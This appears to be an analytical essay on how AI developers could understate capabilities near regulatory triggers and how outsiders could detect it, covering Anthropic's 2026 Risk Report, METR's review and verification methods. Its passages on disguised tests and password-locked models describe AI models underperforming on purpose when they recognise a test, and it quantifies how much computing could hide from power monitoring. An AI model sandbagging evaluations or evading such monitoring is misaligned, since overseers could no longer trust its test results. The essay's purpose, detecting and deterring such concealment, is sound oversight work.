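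The choice of tests can have the same effect. Suppose a trigger applies when a model averages 50% on a set of tests. A model that scores 58%, 55% and 40% on three tests averages 51%, above the trigger. If the developer adds a harder test on which the model scores 42%, the average drops to 48.75%. Developers have good reason to add harder tests as the old ones become too easy. An outsider would want to know whether the developer picked the new test before or after seeing the score.

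Some models may not appear in a report. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its released models every three to six months. The report must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either through automated research or by acting against its developer's intentions. This includes, at a minimum, any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If a model does most of the research but people still direct it, the company must judge whether to include it.

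Each report describes the models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If a significantly riskier internal model arrives between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days. But the 30 days start when the company determines that the model is riskier, which may be well after its staff began using it.

A developer can also withhold evidence. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but the company must disclose that each redaction exists, so readers know that something is missing. They get no such warning about evidence that the developer leaves out of the report. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in its February report, but the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't examine. Anthropic shared some of this evidence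 with METR, but METR did not review whether leaving it out of the report was appropriate.

### The lowest of five runs

Test scores vary from run to run, partly because a model's answers involve chance, so a developer can also choose among runs. Suppose a model's true ability is 53%, the trigger is at 50%, and independent runs vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one run falls below the trigger 27% of the time. The chance that the lowest of k runs does so is

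1 − (1 − 0.274)<sup>k</sup>

A developer that ran the test five times and published only the lowest score would appear to be below the trigger about 80% of the time. That score would average about 47%, nearly 6 points below the true value.

| Number of runs | Lowest run is below 50% (true ability 53%) | Average of all runs is below 50% (true ability 53%) | Lowest run is below 50% (true ability 60%) |
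|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 2% |
| 5 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| 10 | 96% | 3% | 21% |

Running a test more times makes the average score more accurate, but reporting only the lowest score becomes more misleading. Readers could correct for this if they knew that the published score was the lowest of five, so the number of runs matters as much as the score. The last column shows that reporting the lowest score mainly helps developers whose models are close to the trigger. A developer whose model is far above it would need to choose a weaker version or a different test.

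A developer can do this without planning to. It might get 54%, suspect a fault in the test, and rerun it until the result looks reasonable. If it stops at the first score below 50%, it will need between three and four runs on average. When runs use the same questions, as they often do, their scores are more alike, so repeating the test helps less than in the table.

### Choosing the highest score on a leaderboard

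Developers have also selected results in the opposite direction, to get high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. It let some developers test several unreleased versions in private and then decide which to make public. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested in the run-up to Llama 4's release in 2025.

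"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much luck could contribute by submitting two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and several other companies' models ranked between them. A developer that published only the higher rating would have gained 17 points without improving the model.

The site's operators replied that testing before release helps developers find the version that people prefer, and that any developer is free to submit more versions than others. The winning version may indeed be better, and users benefit if the developer releases it, but a difference in quality can't explain a gap between identical copies. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, though this doesn't affect the experiment with the copies.

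Meta also chose which version to advertise. When it announced Llama 4 Maverick, it cited the leaderboard rating of an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model people could download.

A developer trying to stay below a trigger could use the same private tests and publish the lowest score instead of the highest. The leaderboard study is good evidence that companies select results when the rules allow it and they benefit, but it doesn't show that any company has done so on a test of dangerous abilities.

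### What Anthropic published in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the best-documented case of an understated result near a capability trigger. It covered the company's models as of July 15 and assessed, among other things, whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress. A doubling would meet the company's threshold for automated research.

In the report, Anthropic disclosed a good deal that it could have kept quiet. It described an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than its top model and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products. In *Anthropic Risk Report*,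 the blogger thezvi welcomed the disclosures, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

The public version was less informative than the private one about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

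METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the indicators in the private version. METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since "less than two" is equally true of 1.97 and 1.2. Anthropic's staff thought the company might already have crossed the threshold, and readers of the public version couldn't tell.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Its criticism was about how close the company was to the threshold.

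### METR's investigation

METR read the report. From August 12 to October 29, its staff also examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

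Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Part of the evidence was a benchmark index, which combines scores from many tests into a single measure of ability.

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
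| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| Benchmark index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Benchmark index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff's informal estimates of their own speed | About 12 |

The main analysis has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this accounts only for error in each model's score and not, as Brinsa points out, for the choice of which models to include. The table has figures both above and below 2, and someone who preferred either result could have chosen one and defended it reasonably.

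The staff's estimate of 12 is more consistent with the others than it looks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that faster researchers speed up only part of the process. Better models also need more computing power, and AI isn't making that grow any faster, so doubling overall progress might require training methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power available for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to speed up by the square of that two- to threefold increase, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to 10.

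On November 6 Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence. The published figures make the claim plausible, but METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average since March 2024, whereas the policy's threshold is double the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. If that fastest rate was 20% above METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would be only 1.67 times the policy's baseline. METR's comparison could also understate the speedup, because AI may already have been helping during its baseline period.

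METR also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, so the policy's automation condition was probably easier to meet.

### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

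This reason is stronger for Anthropic than it would be for most companies, because if the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, publishing the methods that sped it up could increase the danger. But Anthropic therefore has the strongest grounds to withhold any evidence that it has crossed this threshold. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings and list the kinds of evidence involved, but readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

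Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where METR noted otherwise, none of the companies withheld information that was important to the report's conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review, but did neither. Some evidence is easier to share, and the research that makes a company faster may be the hardest to share.

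### Anthropic's declaration

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to declare that it had met the threshold, relying partly on what it expected from future models.

The policy's "observe or expect" wording allowed this, but the same wording was in force in August. If Anthropic had expected a doubling then, it should have declared the threshold met, even with an estimate of 1.97. In its private report, Anthropic called a crossing plausible, which is weaker than expecting one. It could have changed its view in good faith after three more months of progress, but outsiders haven't seen the forecasts that would show when it did.

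The declaration was voluntary in that no regulator required it and, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, Anthropic could have kept reporting that it had not observed a doubling. But by then it had other reasons to be frank. METR had just published a figure of about 2, and a company that misleads investors in a securities filing can face lawsuits.

Anthropic declared in November that it had crossed its threshold. In August it had understated how close its own staff believed it was, which is what one would expect from selective reporting. But the central estimate was below 2, and its staff thought the true figure was probably lower still. Someone summarising that estimate in a sentence might have written "not yet by a factor of 2" without meaning to mislead. Anthropic also gave METR the private version and let it publish the criticism, which would be odd if it were trying to hide the difference.

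Anthropic also had less to gain from hiding a crossing than it would have under a rule that halted training, because meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige the company to stop. To show intent, an investigator would need something like drafts or messages explaining why Anthropic left the sentence about exceeding 2 out of the public version.

Crossing the automated-research threshold bears directly on selective reporting because Anthropic's policy then requires an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and has significant redactions. Below the threshold, the company doesn't have to arrange a review unless the trust that helps oversee it asks. When Anthropic concluded in August that it was below the threshold, that also meant it didn't have to let anyone check the conclusion. The public learned about the 1.97 figure because Anthropic let METR do a review anyway.

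## Evidence that would separate a halt from concealment

METR could challenge Anthropic's claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" because it had seen the underlying data. Most outsiders see only the published result, which isn't enough to distinguish a halt from concealment. Economists and emissions testers have dealt with similar problems for years. Most of their methods carry over to AI, but using them requires data that developers rarely give outsiders.

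### Records kept for other reasons

French payroll records were good evidence partly because employers had to keep them accurate for pensions. An AI developer's nearest equivalents are chip logs, electricity bills, cloud invoices and records of how people use its models. The developer needs these records to run its business, so falsifying them would be harder than writing a misleading safety report.

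Chip logs are probably the most useful evidence, because a developer that stops training has to leave its chips idle or use them for something else. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log every job with details such as its owner, chip type and data, then classify the jobs and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify. In their illustration, a developer normally spends 66% of its computing on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. If it slows down, the shares become 20% and 51%.

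A change like that would be good evidence of restraint only if the developer also reported its total computing. A developer with 3.3 times as many chips as before could use just 20% of its computing for capabilities work and still do as much of that work as it used to.

A developer could also use another company's chips, or label capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about these two loopholes because neither requires an outright lie. They argue that their basic method wouldn't withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a developer that declares 20% might really use 26%, which is still far below 66%. The 6% is their estimate for a proposed system, not a result from a working one.

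Chip logs can show that training stopped, but not what the model could already do when it stopped. Records of internal use are better evidence of that. If a developer declares that its model can't complete a week-long research project, but its usage logs contain dozens of such projects that the model finished alone, the declaration is wrong, whatever the test score was. Usage logs could also mislead, because they may not record how much the staff helped, and staff tend to give a model jobs they already know it can do.

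Once a model is public, its users' results provide another check. If users keep finding software flaws with a model that tested as unable to find them, something is wrong with the test. But users tend to publish only their successes. If a million people each try once and the model succeeds one time in 10,000, about 100 people will have a success to report. An investigator therefore also needs the number of attempts, which usually only the developer has.

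Spending is weaker evidence. A real halt should reduce purchases of training data and specialised labour, but payments for chips and buildings may continue for years under old contracts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes financial audits only as a supplement to stronger checks.

### Outside tests and unfamiliar tasks

Armenian auditors recalculated firms' income and checked whether the cluster shrank. Outside testers could similarly retest a model that its developer had declared below a trigger. They would need full access, a large budget and the developer's own test records. A score above the trigger would contradict the declaration, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had hidden the ability or failed to find it.

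They would also need to know that the model they tested is the one the developer uses. This part of the problem looks solvable. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving which model version is running as tractable with current methods. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a cryptographic system in which a developer commits to one model and then proves that each answer came from it. Such a proof would expose a developer that substituted a weaker model for the test, but not a model that deliberately answers badly, because those answers would still come from the committed model.

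Emissions testers changed one condition at a time. AI testers could do the same, for example by disguising a hacking task as an ordinary repair job. A model that underperforms only when it recognises a test should then improve, while one that lacks the ability should still fail.

The disguised forms may also be easier, so testers need to try them on other models. Suppose a suspect model scores 30% on 100 tasks in the familiar form and 50% on 100 in the disguised form, while a large group of other models improves by 4 points on average. The suspect has gained 16 points more than the others. With so few tasks, chance could account for about 13 points either way, so the difference is probably real, but the margin is small. Some harmless models also improve a lot when the prompt changes, according to researchers in the UK auditing game.

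If a model does no better on a different version of a task, that is only weak evidence that it isn't concealing ability, because a password-locked model would fail every version without the password. Published test questions cause the opposite problem. A model that has memorised the answers will do worse when the questions take an unfamiliar form, even if it has never concealed anything.

### What happens when a trigger moves

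In Hungary, declared pay doubled almost immediately when the default changed. If a regulator raised an AI trigger, a developer that had been hiding its model's ability could likewise reveal it within days, but one that had stopped would have to train a better model first.

The time needed to train a new model can be calculated. Suppose the model needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the developer has declared 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Together the chips do 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so training takes about 145 days. If the developer presents the model two weeks after the change, it must have done most of the training beforehand or used far more chips than it declared.

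The calculation is less reliable if the developer kept improving its methods during the halt. If a rule delays only the training runs, better methods accumulate unused, and ability may jump when the runs resume. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this a "software overhang". If a year of research cuts the operations needed to a third, the 145-day run takes 48 days. An honest developer would then look more like one that had been hiding a model. Extra training on an existing model can take even less time.

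A developer with a hidden model could wait five months before revealing it, so a slow improvement is less informative than a sudden one. Investigators would want chip logs from the waiting period to see whether any training took place. Regulators could hardly raise a safety trigger just to run this experiment, so they would have to use changes made for other reasons, such as a developer rewriting its own policy.

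### A gap that opens at the trigger

The most convincing evidence of concealment in France was that many firms above the threshold reported exactly 49 employees. The equivalent for AI would be a gap between declared and independently measured ability that widens just above the threshold.

In the invented example below, the trigger is a score of 50, and outside testers have measured seven versions of a model. One developer's tests are equally weak at every level. The other reports its scores almost accurately until they would cross the trigger.

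| Outside testers' score | Declared after equally weak tests | Gap | Declared by a developer avoiding the trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 | 6 | 39 | 1 |
| 46 | 40 | 6 | 45 | 1 |
| 49 | 43 | 6 | 48 | 1 |
| 51 | 45 | 6 | 49 | 2 |
| 54 | 48 | 6 | 49 | 5 |
| 58 | 52 | 6 | 49 | 9 |
| 70 | 64 | 6 | 69 | 1 |

The average gap is larger for the developer with weak tests, and two of its versions (51 and 54) are above the trigger while it declares them below. But its reporting does not change at 50. The other developer's gap grows by one point for each point of the model's ability, as it did in France, and closes at 70, where it has become too large to hide. With a halt trigger, the gap might not close, because the developers furthest above the trigger may have the most to gain from hiding.

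An investigator might find this pattern with data from a single AI developer. Outsiders could test 30 or 40 saved versions of a model and compare their results with what the developer recorded at the time. They could do the same for an ability with no trigger, such as ordinary programming. If the two sets of results start to differ at 50 for hacking but not for programming, a general fault in the developer's testing is unlikely to be the reason.

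Versions that did well with the outside testers partly by luck will also seem to have understated scores, but that gap should grow gradually across the whole range instead of starting at the trigger. An honest team that rechecks only its alarming scores is harder to distinguish from deliberate hiding, because it would produce much the same pattern. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the trigger affects what the developer reports, but weaker evidence that the developer is lying.

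### Counting developers near a trigger

It would be much easier to count how many developers report a score just below the trigger. Suppose there are six, and each has a 10% chance of falling in that band for ordinary reasons. If their results are independent, the chance that exactly k of them do is

P(k) = [6! / (k!(6 − k)!)] × 0.1<sup>k</sup> × 0.9<sup>6−k</sup>

At least one developer will be in the band 47% of the time, two or more 11% of the time, and three or more 1.6% of the time, so two developers just below the trigger would be unremarkable. Among 1,000 firms with the same 10% chance, we would expect about 100 in the band, and 130 would be hard to explain by luck.

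The 1.6% figure that might make three developers out of six look suspicious assumes that each has a 10% chance of being in the band. Nobody can measure that chance without knowing how scores would be distributed if there were no trigger. If it is 20%, three or more will be in the band 9.9% of the time. AI developers also copy each other's methods and buy similar chips, so their models tend to reach the same ability at about the same time. In the extreme case where all six always move together, a 10% chance for each means that all six will be in the band 10% of the time.

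Someone who checks many triggers will also eventually find a cluster by chance. With ten unrelated triggers and the original 10% chance, at least one will have three or more developers just below it about 15% of the time. Even a cluster that the trigger caused could consist entirely of developers that had stopped.

### The 150-kiloton dispute

Independent measurements can also be wrong, and they can make an honest party look guilty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. American seismologists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the waves that reached distant recording stations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula for large explosions in Nevada:

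log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25m − 4.95

Here m is the magnitude of the seismic waves that travel through the body of the Earth. The largest Soviet tests after the treaty measured about 6.2. For that magnitude, the formula gives a base-10 logarithm of the yield of 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.8, which corresponds to about 631 kilotons, more than four times the limit.

But the main Soviet test site was near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the older, colder rock below transmits these waves well. The hot rock deep beneath the Nevada site absorbs much of their energy, so the same bomb looked bigger if it exploded in Kazakhstan. To compare tests at the two sites, seismologists had to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude, and the verdict depended on the size of that correction.

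| Correction | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2, which the US government adopted in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, which Evernden and Marsh preferred for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |
| 0.5 | 150 kilotons |

The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating the limit. Evernden and Marsh blame the accusation on a correction that was too small, but others thought even that correction was an excuse. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complains that the Carter administration "corrected" apparent violations of around 300 kilotons instead of confronting Moscow, and quotes an expert who said the US had adjusted its criteria so that Soviet tests would count as within the limit.

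That worry is reasonable, because an inspection is worthless if the inspector can adjust the instrument until the suspect passes. In this case, though, seismologists had shown in the early 1970s that the two regions differed, before there was a limit to violate. Evernden and Marsh also had evidence that didn't depend on the disputed waves. Surface waves, which the deep rock barely affects, and the arrival times of the body waves both implied a correction of about 0.45 at Semipalatinsk.

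They also compared the two countries' testing histories. Without a correction, the early Soviet programme had oddly few small tests, but with a large correction it resembled the American one. I would give this comparison, on its own, less weight than the surface-wave evidence because it assumes that both countries designed their weapons in similar ways.

Even with a correction of 0.45, the estimated yields of the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons, above the limit of 150. Evernden and Marsh expected further details of the local geology to explain the difference, and argued that the Soviet Union would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Their evidence makes serious cheating look unlikely, but it doesn't prove that every test was within the limit.

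Random error also caused accusations. About half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will appear to exceed the limit, even if the country is honest. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests after 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, though the number depends on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit.

The two governments settled the matter by measuring explosions together. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the success of these Joint Verification Experiments led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. The treaty's verification rules include seismic monitoring for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, data exchange, and measurement of the shock wave close to the explosion.

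An AI developer that had really halted could face a similar accusation. Suppose its model can solve 40% of a certain type of task, and the trigger is at 50%. If a fifth of the test questions leaked into the training data and the model memorised the answers, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%. Repeating the test won't correct the error, just as applying the Nevada formula to more Soviet explosions wouldn't have. The testers need fresh questions or a different kind of evidence.

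Testing teams also need a reference case, comparable to an explosion of known size. The closest they have is a model whose ability is known because other researchers built it, such as the locked and harmless models in the UK auditing game. If a team can't tell those models apart, its verdict on a real developer should carry little weight.

Random error is more dangerous with AI than it was with bomb tests, because a developer can test privately first and plan to benefit from a low reading. A country couldn't do this because it couldn't know in advance how a bomb test would register on foreign instruments.

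### What inspectors can measure today

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI agreements into four tasks: checking that a developer's account of its computing is accurate, that its models have the required properties, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly treats the location of chips, the absence of large training runs and the authenticity of evaluations as separate goals. A capability trigger depends most on authentic evaluations, but much of the recent experimental work is about chips.

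Some of the data already exist because cloud companies record chip-hours, power and network use to bill customers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But an inspector can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone. Chip location is also becoming easier to check. Nvidia announced on November 30 that cloud companies outside the US would have to prove where their rented-out data-centre chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. This helps to find missing chips but doesn't show what the chips are computing.

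More detailed electrical measurements can reveal some of that. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. Using five-second recordings, their classifier could distinguish training from ordinary model use and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before.

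*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a narrower check that compares the current a chip draws with a reference recording of the work its owner has declared. The check caught all 188 hidden episodes of prohibited training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 had its own monitor with that false alarm rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. They could ignore most of these by looking for simultaneous alarms on many chips, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. A corrupted reference recording is a bigger problem, because the check can then fail without warning.

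It is harder to work out how much computing a determined cheat could hide. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest amount of hidden work that power readings can't rule out. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, they found that this was 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case, and that a schedule designed to keep energy use unchanged could hide at least 41%. Under the strictest conditions, which include letting inspectors rerun the declared work, the hidden share fell to 5.9%.

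In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 5.9% is 5,900 chips, which in a year could do about three quarters of the computing in the 145-day training run described earlier. Power readings could therefore support a claim that a developer has stopped most of its training, but they couldn't rule out a smaller secret run.

Network records could narrow that margin. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The method provides evidence of how the chips were used, but does not establish whether the work was allowed.

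None of these measurements shows how capable a model is. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how governments could turn broad aims into claims that inspectors can check, and reports that the available methods vary in maturity. One such claim is "Nobody used these chips for training in November", which is much easier to check than "This model can't help a novice make a weapon". Baker and colleagues warn that a model may pass a specific test even though the rule hasn't achieved its purpose.

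They expect cheats to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reaches a similar conclusion about the technical tools in his overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. He expects that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a known data centre is off, but a shutdown also stops work that the agreement would have allowed, and it doesn't show what the models already trained there can do.

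## Auditors, penalties and the choice between halting and hiding

Even with better tools for inspecting AI developers, somebody has to choose the inspectors, pay them and act on what they find. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much these arrangements matter by changing them for about half of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

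### Auditors who depended on their clients

Since 1996, Gujarat's heavily polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit, with pollution readings from three visits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported violations risked losing business. The state could decertify auditors for false reports, and no auditor could serve a plant for more than three years in a row. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, but plants paid only about 24,000 ($480), so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

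In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the state regulator randomly assigned auditors to plants in the treatment group and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

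The colleges also checked some plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors in that system had reported particulate air pollution between 75% and 100% of the legal limit at 73% of plants, and above the limit at only 7%. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. The cluster just below the limit existed only in the declared figures, as with the French firms at 49 employees.

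The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Measuring costs money, so some auditors probably wrote down a figure just under the limit without checking whether the plant was clean or dirty.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
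| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system. Better incentives therefore made existing auditors more honest, and the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors.

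The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked, an auditor could collect a higher fee without measuring anything. And as long as plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

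### Why honest reports led to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Those plants had long records of violations, which is a reason to think the readings were genuine.

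An honest report gives a plant a reason to cut pollution only if the regulator will act on it. Gujarat's regulator acted mostly against the worst offenders. When its own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity less than 10% of the time. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so over 70% of the time. The reductions in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face these penalties if their pollution was reported accurately.

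The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Plants slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on getting under it. A halt trigger requires developers to stop when they reach it, so slowing down afterwards isn't enough. If regulators punished only developers far above the trigger, even honest evaluations would produce few real halts. Regulators would have to act on small crossings too, even though these are the hardest to prove.

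The results may also overstate the reform's benefits, because the experiment lasted only two years. With more time, auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges that checked them. About 30% of plants submitted no audit report in a given year, and the researchers think these included especially dirty plants in the old system. An AI rule would similarly need a penalty for submitting no evaluation, or the developers with the most to hide would not submit one.

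### Adapting the Gujarat system to AI

A regulator could copy most of the design. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign an evaluator, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. But repeating 20% of them would not be enough, because there are so few frontier models. At that rate, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked, while an evaluator who falsifies three reports a year has only a 49% chance. The regulator should probably recheck every result just below a trigger.

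Assigning a new evaluator each time would also waste effort, because each one would need time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need this kind of time to get started.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder to copy from Gujarat, where both teams used the same standard equipment. Two AI evaluation teams that use equally weak prompts will agree and earn the bonus, though both have missed the model's real ability. A regulator could instead pay more to a team that gets the model to do something the developer said it couldn't. This bonus would be fairly safe as long as the tasks hadn't leaked, because a team can easily fake a failure but has to produce a working solution to show a success.

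### Publishing triggers and tests

Regulators must also decide how much to reveal in advance. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) studies an Italian scheme for small firms and the self-employed. At tax time, official software showed each firm how much revenue the authority expected from a similar business. Firms that declared at least that amount were exempt from audits under the scheme.

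Telling firms the threshold leads some to declare more revenue and others to declare less. Suppose the software predicts revenue of 100. Three firms that would have declared 90 now declare 100 to avoid an audit, while a fourth that would have declared 110 lowers its declaration to 100 because it learns that this is enough. Total declared revenue rises from 380 to 400. If one firm would have declared 90 and three would have declared 110, the total would fall from 420 to 400.

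The gains were larger in Italy, where Di Gregorio and Paradisi estimate that disclosing the thresholds raised average declared revenue by 6.3 to 7.7% compared with keeping them secret. This estimate comes from a model, but a later reform gives it some support. From 2011, Italy gradually increased the advantages of declaring enough to meet the threshold. Firms in the affected sectors moved towards the threshold from both sides, and their average reported profits rose by 16.2% over six years.

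Publishing an AI trigger would not necessarily make developers more honest, because a developer reaches safety by declaring less, whereas an Italian firm reaches it by declaring more. Both effects of disclosure would then favour low scores, since a developer slightly above the trigger would know exactly how much ability it had to hide.

But a developer can't stop at a trigger it doesn't know about, so a regulator has to publish a halt rule's trigger before training. The Italian timing is more useful for the test itself. Firms learned their threshold only after the year had ended, when they could change what they declared but not what they had produced. A regulator could likewise choose the exact tasks and conditions after a developer has committed to a final version of its model. Volkswagen could program its cars for the emissions test because it knew the conditions years ahead.

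General testing standards can be public, since developers need them to check their own models. Gujarat's auditors knew that the colleges would repeat one in five readings, but not which ones.

Following the Italian scheme, a regulator could also reward developers that report high ability. It could estimate a model's expected ability from its training compute and inspect the developer less if it declared at least that much. This might work for a safeguards trigger. Under a halt trigger, however, no developer would accept a halt to avoid an inspection, and a developer that had really limited its model's ability would look suspicious.

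### The rules in December 2026

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

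In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

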